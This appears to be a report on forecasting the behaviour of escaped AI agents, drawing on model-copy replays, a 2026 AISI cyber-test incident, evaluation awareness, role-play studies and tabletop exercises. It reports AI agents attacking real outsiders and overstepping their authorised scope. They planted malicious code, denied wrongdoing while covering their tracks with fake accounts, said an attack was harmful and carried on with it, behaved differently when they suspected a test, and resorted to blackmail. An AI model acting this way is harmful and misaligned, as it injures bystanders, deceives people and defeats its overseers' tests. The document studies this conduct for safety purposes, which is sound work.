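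Tests on copies make conditional forecasts much easier to check. Suppose the company wants to know whether its agent will move to another server if the hosting company threatens to suspend the account. It can run copies of the agent with and without the threat. If the copies moved in 40 of 50 simulated runs with the threat and 10 of 50 without it, the company would have good reason to ask the host to cut the connection without warning.

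### How a replay works

In a replay, investigators run the same or a similar model in a reconstruction of an incident. They pick a point in the agent's records shortly before the act they want to explain, and restore the information the agent had then, including its instructions, notes and the results of earlier commands. They may also change a detail. Then they let the model continue in a simulation of the outside world and count how often it repeats the act. One run isn't enough, because models choose their words partly at random, so the same start can lead to different actions.

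Repeating the situation unchanged shows whether the act was a fluke. If the act becomes rarer when investigators correct one of the agent's mistaken beliefs, that belief probably contributed to it. Putting a different model in the same situation shows how much the act depends on the model rather than the situation. A change that makes no difference is harder to interpret, because the agent may have ignored the new information, disbelieved it or never noticed it. Investigators therefore need to check whether the agent noticed the change and how it interpreted it.

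Many earlier tests had no such comparisons. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticized many studies of scheming for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A year later, AISI had to investigate an incident of its own.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network to find a flag. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and without the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

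These figures do not establish how often either model misbehaves. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent. One agent publicly posted instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack by the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when their instructions were sound.

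In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a project whose name matched one of the exercise's theme words. That project led it to a second developer, whose software it decided to sabotage. It expected a machine in the simulated network to install the software's next update, which would let the agent in. Neither developer had anything to do with the test. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second fake account to vouch for its work. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI discovered this on July 28, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor.

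### Replaying the attack

AISI announced its replays in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks an agent's software periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let copies of the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the internet, so the copies could not harm anyone.

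The original summary called the developers "personas", and the researchers replaced this and similar misleading words in every run. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the agent was on the live public internet, that one developer's account was much older than the exercise, and that the attack would affect real people. They did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

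The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack but not what it did. When the researchers gave it about four clarifications and asked it directly instead of letting it continue, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they let it continue, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. Although 25 runs is a small sample, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 89 per cent.

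The researchers then added a section telling the agent not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The order clearly worked better than the facts had, but with only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that developers would normally put such an order in the main instructions, not in a summary.

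These results weaken the simplest explanation of the incident, which is that the agent attacked because it thought the developers were part of the exercise. If that were the reason, correcting the mistake should have reduced the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model used motivated reasoning, meaning that it tended to reach whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17 per cent, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the target could not be an outsider.

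Mistaken belief may still have played some part. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although most of what it saw suggested otherwise. This happened even in runs with all 16 clarifications. Telling an agent the truth may therefore not be enough to stop it, and correcting the Hugging Face attackers' mistake about their scorer might have had just as little effect.

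Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes replays of the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack. Anthropic also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. In six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the evaluation, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. A responder who had seen one of these runs would have had a fair idea of what to guard against in the next.

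XenoSpectrum adds that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Järviniemi and colleagues started their replays after the agent had posted a malicious message on the project's page, which may be why the facts made so little difference. A forecaster needs to know how far an agent's misconduct has already progressed. For an escaped agent, tests that begin partway through the misconduct are probably more relevant than tests that begin before it. UK AISI ran both kinds in separate work on whether models would sabotage safety research.

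### A hundred other scenarios

A replay covers only one situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they classified the reasons stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
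|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

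GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but their results support different forecasts. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because something seemed to be blocking it, so it might well attack an easier target. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text before the planned end in 153 of its 200 runs.

### Asking a model what it would do

Interviewing a copy would have misled the responders in this case, though it would be much quicker than running the copy hundreds of times. Mythos 5 would have told them that the attack was wrong, and then carried on with it. Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, six often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people, and only Opus 5.5 did not attack. However, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between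 what the models said and what they did in just three models.

Training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues could not test this explanation because they lacked details of how the companies had trained the models.

Their questions asked for a judgement about the attack, which is different from a prediction. A smoker can call smoking harmful and still correctly predict having a cigarette after lunch. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions. Llama 70B was right about itself 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on examples of Llama's behaviour, was right about Llama 31.8 per cent of the time. So a model can have some knowledge of itself that an observer doesn't get from watching it. But the researchers could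 not produce this ability on more complex tasks, and responding to an escape consists almost entirely of such tasks.

Self-prediction can also get worse as a task goes on. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models whether they would succeed at various tasks. All were overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through multi-step tasks. Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer deteriorated in a similar way. Responders should check a model's predictions about itself against what its copies do in replays before using them, though a system trying to mislead them could still lie.

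### Forecasting acts too rare to appear in a test

Opus 5.5 didn't attack in any of 300 runs, but it might still attack in others. When an event hasn't happened in a number of independent runs, statisticians often divide 3 by that number to get an upper limit on its rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Here the limit is 1 per cent, or 10,000 attacks in a million similar runs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a limited test. For each query, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model's response will show the behaviour in question. If *p* is one in a million, the behaviour will almost certainly not appear in a test, but knowing *p* still shows how close the model comes to it. Researchers can sometimes calculate such probabilities directly. A model assigns a probability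 to every token it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of each token in a specific harmful text gives the chance that the model will write it.

The quantity they forecast is the highest *p* among a much larger number of queries than they have tested. They first convert each *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*. The researchers then use extreme-value theory, the statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the theory predicts that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line. The researchers fit a line to the highest scores in their test and extend it until the share reaches one in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries they expect the model to receive. The score at that point is their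 forecast for the worst query.

As a result, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* for the worst query by a constant factor, which is 0.75 in the invented example below.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
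| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions, and made forecasts for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. For the worst query, 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured probability. With an error of that size, the 1 in 2,400 in the table could be anywhere between 1 in 240 and 1 in 24,000. A company could learn from such a forecast that it has a problem, but could not estimate how many incidents to expect.

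The method is harder to apply to agents. An attack like Mythos 5's takes many steps and depends on how other people and machines respond, so researchers can't calculate its probability by multiplying token probabilities. They would have to estimate it from repeated runs, which are slow and won't reveal a one-in-a-million chance. The method also assumes that the queries a system gets in use resemble those in the test. It can extend a forecast to more situations of the same kind, but an escaped agent is likely to meet new kinds.

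Later work has tried to draw test situations from real use. OpenAI's September 2026 safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Sol, cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, forecast misaligned behaviour using simulations of the company's internal coding traffic. Searching old records can also reveal rare acts that nobody noticed at the time. After its incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

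### Models that recognise a test

A copy may act differently in a replay because it has worked out that it is in one. If it thinks the internet is simulated, it might attack targets it would otherwise leave alone, which would make the measured rate of harmful behaviour too high. The rate would be too low if the copy behaved better than usual because it thought researchers were testing its conduct. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reports this second pattern in an experiment that gave Claude Opus 4 the chance to blackmail an engineer. The model did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test.

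Both problems affected AISI's study. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of the 100-scenario runs, so its 32 per cent rate is hard to interpret, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often.

The newer models' low attack rates could therefore reflect better conduct or better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. AISI's caution seems right, since its results can't separate the two explanations. A low rate might persist after an escape if it came from training, but it might not if the models behaved well only because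 they recognised the test.

Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to conceal where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who its operator was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts.

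Models also mistake reality for a test, as Mythos 5 did with the developers. In 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. An escaped system might do real damage while reasoning that nothing around it was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model writes that it knows it is in one.

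### When the copy no longer matches the system

Responders may not have access to the model they need to test. Somebody else may own it, or its developer may have restricted access to it, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Testing a closely related model instead is risky because it may behave very differently. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of AISI's scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, although they were released within months of each other.

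Replays of a single agent can also miss what a group would do. Suppose each of 30,000 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board. In a test of 100 agents, probably none would do it, but there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 30,000 would. Once the board exists, the other agents are in a different situation from the one investigators tested. Investigators could give a copy the real messages from the board, but they couldn't know how the other agents would have responded to anything new the copy posted. To find out, they would have to run many copies together, which costs far more and is harder to repeat.

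An escaped system also keeps learning. It may write itself notes, exchange messages with other copies or retrain its own model, while investigators can restore only the last state they have on record. They can partly make up for this by testing the restored copy under several guesses about what has happened since. For example, the escaped system might have found a way to pay for hosting, read news reports of its own escape or seen another copy deleted. If the test copy moves to a new server under nearly all of these guesses, responders can plan for a move without knowing which guess is right. If it moves only when it has money, they should look for the escaped system's payments first.

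## What is learned when people play out the crisis?

Responders who have no copy of the model to test can ask a person to play its part. Armies and companies have rehearsed crises in this way for decades. Rehearsals also train people and expose gaps in plans, so an organiser may find one useful even if it predicts nothing. Few researchers have checked whether rehearsals predict anything. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, did so using real disputes between people, which let them compare each forecast with what had happened.

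### Acting out a dispute

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting how six disputes would end. In one dispute, members of an artists' union occupied a major gallery and demanded money from their government. In another, nurses raised their pay demand after other hospital staff won big increases. Forecasters read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list. Some were students using their own judgement, and 21 were experts in game theory, the mathematics used in the earlier example of a defender with one guard and two targets.

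A third group, mostly students, took the parts of the union, the government or the employer and dealt with one another until they reached a decision. Green counted that decision as their forecast. Armstrong suggested calling this method simulated interaction.

*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) gives results for the five of the six disputes in which the parties responded to one another's moves. Someone picking from the lists at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time. The students using their own judgement were right 27 per cent of the time, the game theorists 28 per cent and the role players 61 per cent.

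Green then checked whether his choice of disputes had put the game theorists at a disadvantage. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) added three disputes of kinds that game theorists preferred. Across eight disputes, the game theorists and the unaided students both scored 31 per cent, and the role players scored 62 per cent. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better than the others.

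People are often advised to imagine a situation from the other side's point of view. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they treated as experts, and 103 second-year university students to do this before forecasting. This hardly improved either group's forecasts.

| Method | Forecasters | Disputes | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the list | None | 9 | 28% |
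| Own judgement | Students | 8 | 31% |
| Game theory | Game theorists | 8 | 31% |
| Imagining the other side's view | Naval postgraduates | 9 | 31% |
| Imagining the other side's view | Second-year students | 9 | 33% |
| Acting out all the parties | Students | 9 | 60% |

The likely reason is that a dispute has several rounds. Someone working alone has to imagine the union's offer, the government's reply and the union's reaction to that reply, and an early mistake makes every later guess unreliable. People acting out the dispute reach the third round by playing the first two, so they don't have to predict it from the start.

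These results weaken the case for a response team asking its most senior person what the other side will do. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's doctoral thesis, reports that experts expected other experts to beat students with every forecasting method, but expertise made no apparent difference. Confidence was no guide to accuracy either. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts were right in 28 per cent of the forecasts they felt sure about and 41 per cent of those they didn't, though with only 103 forecasts, that gap could be chance.

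A single group of role players was still wrong about two times in five. When Green combined the forecasts from all the groups that had acted out the same dispute, the combined forecast was right for seven of the eight disputes. That took 105 role-play forecasts, or about 13 for each dispute. A company that acts out an escape only once can expect accuracy closer to that of a single group.

Repeated runs also show which less likely outcomes are worth preparing for. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley, which ended in a cancelled contract. People using their own judgement had put the chance of cancellation at 12 per cent, and role playing had put it at 42 per cent. Both methods forecast an agreement as the more likely outcome, but only role playing gave much reason to prepare for a cancellation.

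### Doubts about the experiments

Eight or nine disputes is a small number, however many people took part. Armstrong calculated that if role playing and game theory were equally accurate, there would be only a 3 per cent chance of a result as favourable to role playing as the one from the first six disputes. But accuracy varied widely between disputes. The role players were right 82 per cent of the time about the nurses and 29 per cent about the artists. Someone facing a new dispute can't tell in advance how accurate role playing will be.

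Armstrong also considered whether Green had picked disputes that were unusually hard to judge without role playing. He compared the three hardest with the three easiest and found that role playing removed about half the errors in both sets. He thought other features of the design had favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and wanted their method to do well, whereas many role players were students taking part in class.

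Armstrong was not a neutral judge. He had told Green that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept the paper if Green gave reasonable answers to its reviewers, and he later became Green's co-author. But he also invited someone who believed in game theory to repeat the experiments, and a repeat would be stronger evidence than his defence of them.

Another critic, Bolton, objected that role playing itself depends on game theory. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) summarises the argument as being that whoever designs a role-play needs game theory to decide who the parties are and how to set up their conflict. The objection doesn't explain why students given the same disputes did so much better by acting them out than by thinking about them. But it is a good reason to ask who wrote the roles, especially when one role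 is an AI system whose aims the writer had to guess.

Role playing also has limits that its supporters accept. In the sixth dispute, where the parties did not interact, the game theorists beat the role players. In an earlier review of role-playing studies, Armstrong concluded that the method predicts best when two conflicting parties are responding to large changes.

### Forecasting from similar cases

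Role playing takes many people, and a method that needs fewer did nearly as well for some forecasters. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) observe that people who reason from past cases tend to find one that supports their view and stop looking. They illustrate the remedy with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that the others had all taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

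In the full procedure, an organiser describes the situation to at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, without yet judging how similar they are. The expert then notes how each case resembles and differs from the situation, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. The organiser, not the expert, makes the forecast by taking the outcome of the highest-rated case.

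Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight disputes. Experts using their own judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 60 per cent for experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not help.

Suppose five experts use the method to forecast what the copied agent will do if the hosting company cuts it off. One might list the agents that attacked Hugging Face, rated 7, and a computer worm, rated 3. Some of the Hugging Face agents waited when they lost their connection, so this expert would forecast that the copied agent will wait. The exercise takes an hour or two. But hardly anyone has direct experience of a control incident, and those who do mostly know the same few cases from the summer of 2026,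 so five experts may provide little more information than one.

The method also depends on who chooses the cases. Green and Armstrong later applied it to public alarm about global warming, collecting possible analogies and screening them against criteria. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). In a dispute over AI risk, someone could get a reassuring forecast by including only technologies that turned out to be safe, or an alarming one by including only disasters.

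### Would it work if one party were not human?

All the disputes in these experiments were between people. A student who plays a nurse has never negotiated hospital pay but knows what it is like to see a colleague get a bigger rise. That shared experience may be a large part of why students did so well with so little information. Someone playing an AI agent can't draw on that experience in the same way, and may give the agent motives it lacks, such as pride or fear of death.

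The agents in the July attack behaved in some ways that a human player probably wouldn't. Agents that were willing to hack a company obeyed a veto on sending a misleading email. Some gave up their own runs to test something for agents they had no stake in. When Hugging Face cut them off, a few thought the error messages came from a technical fault and waited. A person playing a hacker who had just lost access would more likely assume the victim had noticed.

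But a player might have guessed the agents' real goal more accurately than outside observers did, if the organisers had given the player what the agents had: a task with no solution, a way to calculate the answer, and a research paper suggesting that someone would check how they got it. Most people who have sat an exam would see that they had the answer but needed to make it look earned. Much of what the agents did followed from their situation, and people can be put in a similar one even if their minds work differently.

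The experiments also gave forecasters a list of three to six possible decisions, one of which was right or nearly right. Nobody has such a list for an escaped system. A list drawn up on July 10 might have included stealing the test answers, stealing customer data and giving up, but it would probably have left out searching another company's servers for clues about the scorer. Role players can do something that isn't on a list. But the 60 per cent figure measures how often they reached a known kind of ending, such as a strike or a settlement, and not how often they would correctly predict an action nobody had listed.

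There is a stronger case for applying Green's and Armstrong's results to the humans in the crisis than to the AI agent. The copied agent's next actions depend on whether the hosting company cooperates, whether the agent's developer admits the escape and whether the police seize the server. People with conflicting interests make those decisions in response to a large change. Organisers could have people play these parties and give the agent's part to the closest AI model they have, connected to a simulated network. This would have the same problems as replays, including that the model might work out it is in a simulation, but it would avoid relying on human instincts for the agent's role, where they are least reliable. Green's and Armstrong's results don't show how accurate this mix of human and AI players would be.

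### What a red team adds

A red team is a group of people who act as the adversary to find out what it could do. Its members try to get past the defences, whereas role players try to behave as the real party would. If the AI company had hired a red team before its agent escaped, the team might have found six ways off the company's network. The company would then have known which gaps to close, but not which one the agent would use, or whether it would try to leave at all.

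A red team assumes from the start that the AI's motives are hostile. When METR had a researcher play a hostile Claude inside Anthropic, his findings helped METR judge what Anthropic's agents could plausibly do. In October, METR (2026) reported a similar three-week exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

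Agents with different motives may look for different weaknesses. Someone paid to attack a company will probably go for its money or customer records, and may never examine the server that distributes software packages. OpenAI's agents went for that server because it was the only thing they could all reach.

A red team that finds a way out proves that one exists, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a few people working for three weeks may miss what over a thousand agents sharing their discoveries would find in a day. Forecasters can still use the routes a team finds to make conditional predictions. If the team found six and the company has closed five, an agent trying to leave is more likely to try the sixth, so the company knows where to watch.

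### RAND's Robot Insurgency

Governments have mostly used tabletop exercises, in which participants take roles and talk through a scripted crisis. The exercise most relevant to loss of control is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes its design and results.

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players represented the interests of their assigned offices but did not have to imitate anyone who had held them. RAND set the crisis in late 2025 or early 2026 and told the players to assume that technology and world politics had changed little by then.

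In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have since spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

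Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four groups, including 7 who had held the most senior posts. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts. When Smith and colleagues write that players in all four runs wanted something, this is therefore evidence of how informed people see such a crisis, but only partly of how a president's advisers would see it.

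The players most wanted to know who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Some players looked for steps that would be useful whoever was responsible.

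In the real attack on Hugging Face, too, days passed before anyone knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. During that time, anyone forecasting the intruder's next move would first have had to consider whether it was a person.

The players also wanted to know what similar attacks might follow in the coming days. The less they knew about this, the more they favoured aggressive and disruptive measures, such as shutting down systems that had not been attacked. A forecast could therefore matter even if it only ruled out some attacks. If analysts could show that the attackers could not reach the power grid for another two days, officials would have less reason to switch parts of it off tonight.

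In the second turn, the players tried to work out the AI's goals and psychology. They said they needed to better understand what might motivate a rogue agent, partly so they could communicate with it. They also wanted to strike back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Players in every run doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines, or even identify those most at risk.

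In two of the runs, the players discussed how the public would react. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that people might wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. They never resolved this, but they agreed that the government would need a clear message.

RAND wrote the AI's moves in advance. The agents spread to factories in the second turn regardless of what the players had recommended in the first, so nobody learned whether a different response would have slowed them. The script also gave the agents no known motive, so players' guesses about their psychology could not be right or wrong. The exercise tests the people responding, and its most useful product for forecasters is a list of the questions officials would ask them, with "Who did it?" ahead of "What does the AI want?"

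Smith and colleagues suggest that players in later runs might be able to identify the attacker quickly. If those players chose much better responses than the first four groups, that would be evidence of how much quick identification helps. Organisers could use the same design to test forecasts, by giving one group a correct prediction of the AI's next move and another group a wrong one, then comparing how much each group changed its plan.

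### When someone plays the AI

In other exercises, a person plays the AI, so it can react. The best-known of these follow *AI 2027*, a written scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI. In one exercise in Washington, the AI openly went rogue. The players shut it down internationally by unplugging the servers, which took a few months. By then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers, and the players judged that they had lost.

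The players' own decisions caused part of that defeat. By switching off so many AI systems, they had also removed the ones that might have helped them fight the hidden one. People can easily miss this kind of consequence when they list options on paper, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone played the AI realistically. The hidden system's final victory does depend on that, but the players didn't play it out. They mostly agreed at the end that it would outmanoeuvre everyone else, perhaps by hacking, manipulating people, or using some method they would never think of. That was a group's opinion about an opponent much cleverer than themselves, and it deserves no more weight than the same opinion given without a game.

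The person who plays the AI has usually read the same arguments as the other participants. A player who knows about instrumental convergence will have the AI hide, copy itself and gather resources, because that is what the theory predicts. If analysts then cite the game as evidence for the theory, they are counting the same argument twice.

A game about competition between countries and companies avoids some of this, because all its main roles are human. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as Google and Baidu as they race to build radically powerful AI. The game's three lead facilitators looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in all.

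Some storylines recurred. Teams spied on one another and stole AI models. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it less priority internally. Governments made policy slowly and usually in reaction to events. Losing teams sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Teams struggled to cooperate and usually managed it only when governments stepped in.

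The forty-three games were all versions of the same one, and the people who ran them also chose which patterns to report, so the games are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the rules make it easy to steal a model, teams will steal models in every game. Green could compare his role players' decisions with what the real parties had done, but nobody can yet do that for most of what happens in Intelligence Rising. The finding that governments are slow is easier to believe because plenty of evidence outside the game supports it. It also matters if an AI system escapes, because a system that could be caught on the first day may be out of reach by the time ministers agree on a plan.

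Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that people play unfamiliar roles badly. Even American players had trouble switching quickly from a president of one party to a president of the other, though both presidents speak the same language, hold the same office and answer to the same voters. People who struggle with a change that small are unlikely to portray an AI agent accurately.

### Exercises about people who use or govern AI

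RAND Europe ran three exercises with the same two-turn format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download, so the ministers lost what influence they had.

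Criminals direct the AI in this crisis, so the next move depends on what they want, and the scenario doesn't involve loss of control. But the officials ran into two problems that would also hamper the response to an escape. They had not agreed beforehand when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge what the model could do and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in the answer. If an AI company's agent escaped, the government would probably get its first forecast from that company.

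AI companies hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

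Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called that idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. An exercise can't settle this disagreement, because its organisers decide at the start that the attack has happened.

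The planning that Curi describes is mostly about politics. The companies want to educate members of Congress now and to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Their planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down but would struggle to do it. Simulated interaction has been shown to improve forecasts like this one, about how people will act in a conflict, but the companies would need people to play the members of Congress and argue back. Executives who only imagine what Congress will do are using the same method as Green and Armstrong's naval students, who did barely better than guessing.

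## How are written scenarios built, and where do they disagree?

Planners who can't gather people for an exercise can write a description of an imagined crisis instead. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, began doing this in the 1950s and borrowed the word "scenario" from film. Most officials preferred not to imagine a nuclear war, but he wanted them to think through how one might start and what they would do in the days afterwards.

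Pierre Wack adapted the method for the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. His first scenarios laid out obvious uncertainties, such as high or low oil prices, and managers could do little with them. He then looked for outcomes that earlier events had settled. His example was that if heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, towns downstream will flood within days. In the oil market, demand was growing fast, while some big exporters already earned more than they could spend and had little reason to keep raising output. Wack's team expected a sharp price rise and was mainly unsure when it would come. When exporters cut supplies in October 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about such a shock. This made the method famous, but it is one company's experience of one crisis, told mostly by the planners themselves.

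Planners now usually start by listing the forces that could shape events. They set aside whatever is already settled, rank the rest by how uncertain each is and how much it matters, and keep the top two. They then choose two possible outcomes for each force, which combine to give four futures. They write a short account of each future and check how their existing plans would fare in it.

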